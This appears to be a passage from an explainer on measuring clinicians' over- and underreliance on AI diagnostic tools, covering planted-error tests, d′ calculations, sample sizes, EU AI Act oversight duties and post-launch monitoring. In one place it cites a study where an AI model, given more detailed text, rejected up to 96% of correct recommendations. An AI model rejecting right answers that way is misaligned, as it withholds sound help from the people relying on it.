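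Readers probably can't tell the two sets apart, so it is more useful to measure whether one label makes them more confident in the wrong belief. Suppose that, in the four cases where the order drove the answer, 80% of readers say "yes, the same answer" under "Model's reasoning" and 55% do under "Evidence". The "Model's reasoning" label would then be leading more doctors to count the tool as an independent second opinion. The other four cases identify readers who seem perceptive only because they say "no" every time. All eight cases should come last, because the question they ask readers to answer would make them suspicious of everything after it.

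### Change the label and nothing else

Every reader should get the same answer, rationale, patient record and time limit. Software should randomly assign each reader to one label for the whole session, with similar numbers of junior and senior staff under each label. A reader who saw three different labels on similar rationales would soon guess what the test was about.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) controlled its material this tightly, but it tested five AI models instead of people. The models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The study kept the recommendation and reviews the same but varied how much checking the accompanying text described and whether each review named its restaurant. Overall, the models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations however detailed the text was. But as the text became more detailed, the most susceptible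 model went from rejecting 58% of the right recommendations to rejecting 96%. That model would have looked almost perfect on a test made up only of planted errors. Doctors may react differently to longer text, but a test of doctors also needs right answers, to show how often they reject them.

Chen and colleagues also recorded whether a model that rejected a wrong recommendation named the requirement that the recommendation broke. A hospital can do the same by asking doctors for a short reason with each rejection. The reasons would distinguish doctors who noticed the missing D-dimer from those who rejected the wrong diagnosis because they never trust the system.

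The test should run on a copy of the software that has no connection to live records. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly adding mistakes to an AI's output and seeing who reports them. In one hypothetical example, about one in a thousand AI-drafted emails to patients contains a planted error, and the system stops the doctor from sending that email. The paper recommends a dedicated test environment where the risks are harder to control, and emergency care fits that description. A false "Pulmonary embolism likely" could lead to a dose of blood thinner before anyone stepped in, and a planted citation could end up in a court filing.

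This safety makes the test less realistic. Readers know they are being tested and probably check more carefully than they would at 4 a.m. on a night shift, so the difference in error rates between two labels is more trustworthy than the error rate under either one. Afterwards, the testers should show readers every planted error. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make staff anxious, or so sceptical that they start rejecting good advice. Keeping the results out of staff appraisals would help with the anxiety.

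### Measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately

The two basic measures are:

acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

The second rate measures overreliance, and underreliance is 100% minus the first rate. In an invented example, ten readers judge 40 cases each under label A, and another ten judge the same cases under label B. That gives 400 judgements per label, 320 of them on right answers.

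| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 304 of 320 (95%) | 280 of 320 (87.5%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 48 of 80 (60%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Right answers rejected | 16 | 40 |
| Total errors | 16 + 48 = 64 | 40 + 28 = 68 |
| Cost, if accepting a wrong answer counts five times | 16 + 5 × 48 = 256 | 40 + 5 × 28 = 180 |

Label A leads to fewer errors overall, but with label B professionals accept 20 fewer wrong answers and reject 24 more right ones. Label B is therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the tool were right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, that threshold would be 2.7.

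Label B's readers may have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may just have become more cautious. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, no matter how cautious she is.

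Label A: d′ = 1.645 − 0.253 ≈ 1.39

Label B: d′ = 1.150 − (−0.385) ≈ 1.54

If label A's readers had kept their d′ of 1.39 but become cautious enough to accept only 35% of wrong answers, as label B's readers did, they would have accepted about 84% of right answers. Label B's readers accepted 87.5%, or about ten more of the 320. So most of B's effect is caution. The rest could be chance, because even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ would run from about −0.35 to 0.64. The hospital might still prefer B, because extra caution is useful when wrong answers are dangerous.

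A companion measure, the criterion, shows how willing readers are to accept answers in general:

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

It is about −0.95 for label A and −0.38 for label B, where a lower number means more willingness to accept. No value is best for everyone. Taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the AI is less accurate (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026).

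The best balance also depends on the costs, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for it. With the example's five-to-one cost ratio, readers with label B's d′ would minimize the cost by accepting about 18% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones, which would cut it from 180 to about 158. By that standard, even label B's readers trust the tool too much. A hospital that couldn't tolerate doctors rejecting about a quarter of the right answers should reconsider the five-to-one ratio.

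d′ can't be calculated when a reader accepts all or none of the wrong answers, which is common when only eight are shown. The usual correction adds a half to the number accepted and one to the number shown. A reader who accepted none of eight would then have an acceptance rate of 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 5.6%.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how these measures can reveal a bias that accuracy alone doesn't. In the experiment, 290 laypeople judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others got help exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and d′ didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to answer that the theme was present, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without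 AI. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to this shift as novices. But their participants were laypeople who differed in knowledge of the task, so a hospital should check its own consultants.

### Work out how many readers to recruit

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% two-sided significance test, the number of judgements under each label is

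n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.60 − 0.35)² ≈ 59.

Only judgements on wrong answers count towards the 59, and the formula treats each as independent. But a trusting doctor tends to accept wrong answers repeatedly, so eight judgements from her provide less information than one from each of eight doctors. If the correlation between judgements by the same doctor is 0.1, the hospital has to multiply the 59 by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, which gives about 100 judgements, or 13 doctors judging eight wrong answers each.

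Comparing two labels would take 26 readers in total. Comparing all three, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the three comparisons, would take about 17 readers per label. Smaller effects need far more readers. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 82 per label, which is more than most hospitals could spare, so several would have to run the test together. A small hospital that finds no significant difference should report that its test could have missed a useful one.

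If all readers see the same eight wrong answers, a single odd case can also skew the result. The testers could prepare 24 wrong answers and give each reader a different eight, matching the sets across labels. The statistical model in Kayser and colleagues accounts for differences between images as well as between readers, and the hospital's analysis should do the same for its cases.

### Look at individual readers

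An average can hide large differences between doctors. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images in three stages at least a day apart, first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with the same estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the scan that resembled parts of earlier scans.

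The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation. The second fall wasn't statistically significant. When the explanation was added, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve. One whose error grew by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

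Some of this variation is probably noise, but no clinician repeated a stage with the same display, so we don't know how much their errors would vary anyway. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice may have helped. Sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so they were less expert at this task than at their usual work.

Nicolson and colleagues also propose a measure of appropriate reliance for numerical answers. For each image, reliance is appropriate if the clinician moves closer to the AI's estimate when it is more accurate than her first one, and doesn't when it is not. Moving towards a worse estimate is overreliance, and failing to move towards a better one is underreliance. Suppose the true age is 210 days, the clinician first says 196 and the AI says 205. If she changes her estimate to 203, her reliance is appropriate.

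By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the estimate alone and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that was not significant. The measure can give odd results when the truth lies between the two estimates. Suppose the true value is 210, the clinician first says 200 and the AI says 222. If she then settles on 210, she is exactly right, but the measure counts this as overreliance because the AI's estimate was slightly worse than her first one. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assesses whether moving toward the AI's estimate was justified, not whether the final estimate improved. A hospital should therefore also report the size of the errors.

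For a diagnosis, the equivalent is to count changes of mind:

harmful switching = switches to the AI's wrong answer ÷ cases where the reader was right first and the AI was wrong

helpful switching = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the reader was wrong first and the AI was right

Both measures require the reader to answer before seeing the AI's answer. They also exclude cases where the reader and the AI agreed from the start, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, those cases can't show whether the reader relied on the AI. If the hospital's live screen shows the AI's answer first, the test should too, and then neither measure can be used.

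The hospital shouldn't rank doctors on so few cases. A doctor who accepts 35% of wrong answers in the long run has about an 11% chance of accepting five or more out of eight. The spread across the whole group is more informative. If doctors vary much more in how often they accept wrong answers than chance would produce, changing the heading for everyone may help some and harm others.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

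Nicolson and colleagues see a gap in the European Union's AI Act, because its rules on human oversight assume that tools for interpreting an AI's output will help the overseer, when some clinicians did worse with explanations. The rules are in Article 14 and apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires designers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

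- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the hospital or other user to put in place, or do both. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. General warnings about automation bias have had mixed results in experiments, though a notice might seem enough on paper. A test of how many wrong answers doctors accept would be much stronger evidence that they can oversee the tool.

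These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and the administration of justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, including medical devices. Most of the earlier guidance gives dates in 2026 and 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in July, explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready.

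A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an independent assessor. A lawyer quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, says this means roughly Class IIa and above, so it would probably include the clot tool. Guidance from the EU's medical device group, MDCG (2025), excludes devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the EU's in-house exemption. In law, the entry on the administration of justice covers tools for courts and similar bodies, so it normally wouldn't include a private firm's contract-review software. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a duty for high-risk systems, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change a tool's classification.

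### What to watch after launch

Hospitals often track the override rate, which is the share of the tool's answers that doctors reject. In the invented example, doctors overrode 12% of answers under label A and 23% under label B. Neither rate shows how many of the rejected answers were wrong. Under label B, doctors accepted 28 of the 80 wrong answers and rejected 40 correct ones. Doctors who rejected 23% of answers at random would have the same override rate, but they would accept about 62 wrong answers and reject about 74 correct ones.

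Experience with ordinary prescribing alerts shows how misleading an override rate can be. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, found that doctors overrode up to 96.2% of alerts. Overrides were more often appropriate for some kinds of alerts, such as those about drug allergies, than for others, such as those about drug interactions or kidney problems. Inappropriate overrides were associated with more harm from drugs.

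One remedy is to check a sample of overrides against patients' charts. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports such a check of 300 overridden alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, and gives the share of overrides that were appropriate. This share is a better measure than the number of overrides, but it could still lead a hospital to choose the wrong label. In the example, 67% of label A's overrides were appropriate (32 of 48), compared with 57% of label B's (52 of 92). Label A has the higher share, although its readers let 20 more wrong answers through.

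The hospital therefore has to check accepted answers too. Of the answers that readers accepted in the example, 13.6% were wrong under label A and 9.1% under label B. Each month, a reviewer could take a random sample of accepted and rejected answers and judge each patient's diagnosis without seeing what the tool had displayed. The hospital can combine these judgments with the total numbers of accepted and rejected answers to estimate how often doctors accept right and wrong answers in live use.

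It should also keep track of:

- **Results by group.** *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends splitting override rates by specialty, ward, seniority and role. A consultant who rejects most answers and a junior who accepts most of them may have different problems.
- **The tool's own accuracy.** If it falls from 90% to 80%, doctors whose habits haven't changed will accept twice as many wrong answers.
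- **Changes to the software or screen.** A redesign can alter the label or move the contrary findings out of sight, so it is as good a reason as a new model to repeat the test with new cases.

Missing outcomes are the hardest problem. If a doctor rejects "Pulmonary embolism likely" and sends the woman home without a scan, her record may never show whether she had a clot. The reviewer shouldn't count the rejection as correct just because she didn't come back. The hospital could phone a sample of such patients a month later, or check whether they visited other hospitals, and it should report how many outcomes it still doesn't know.
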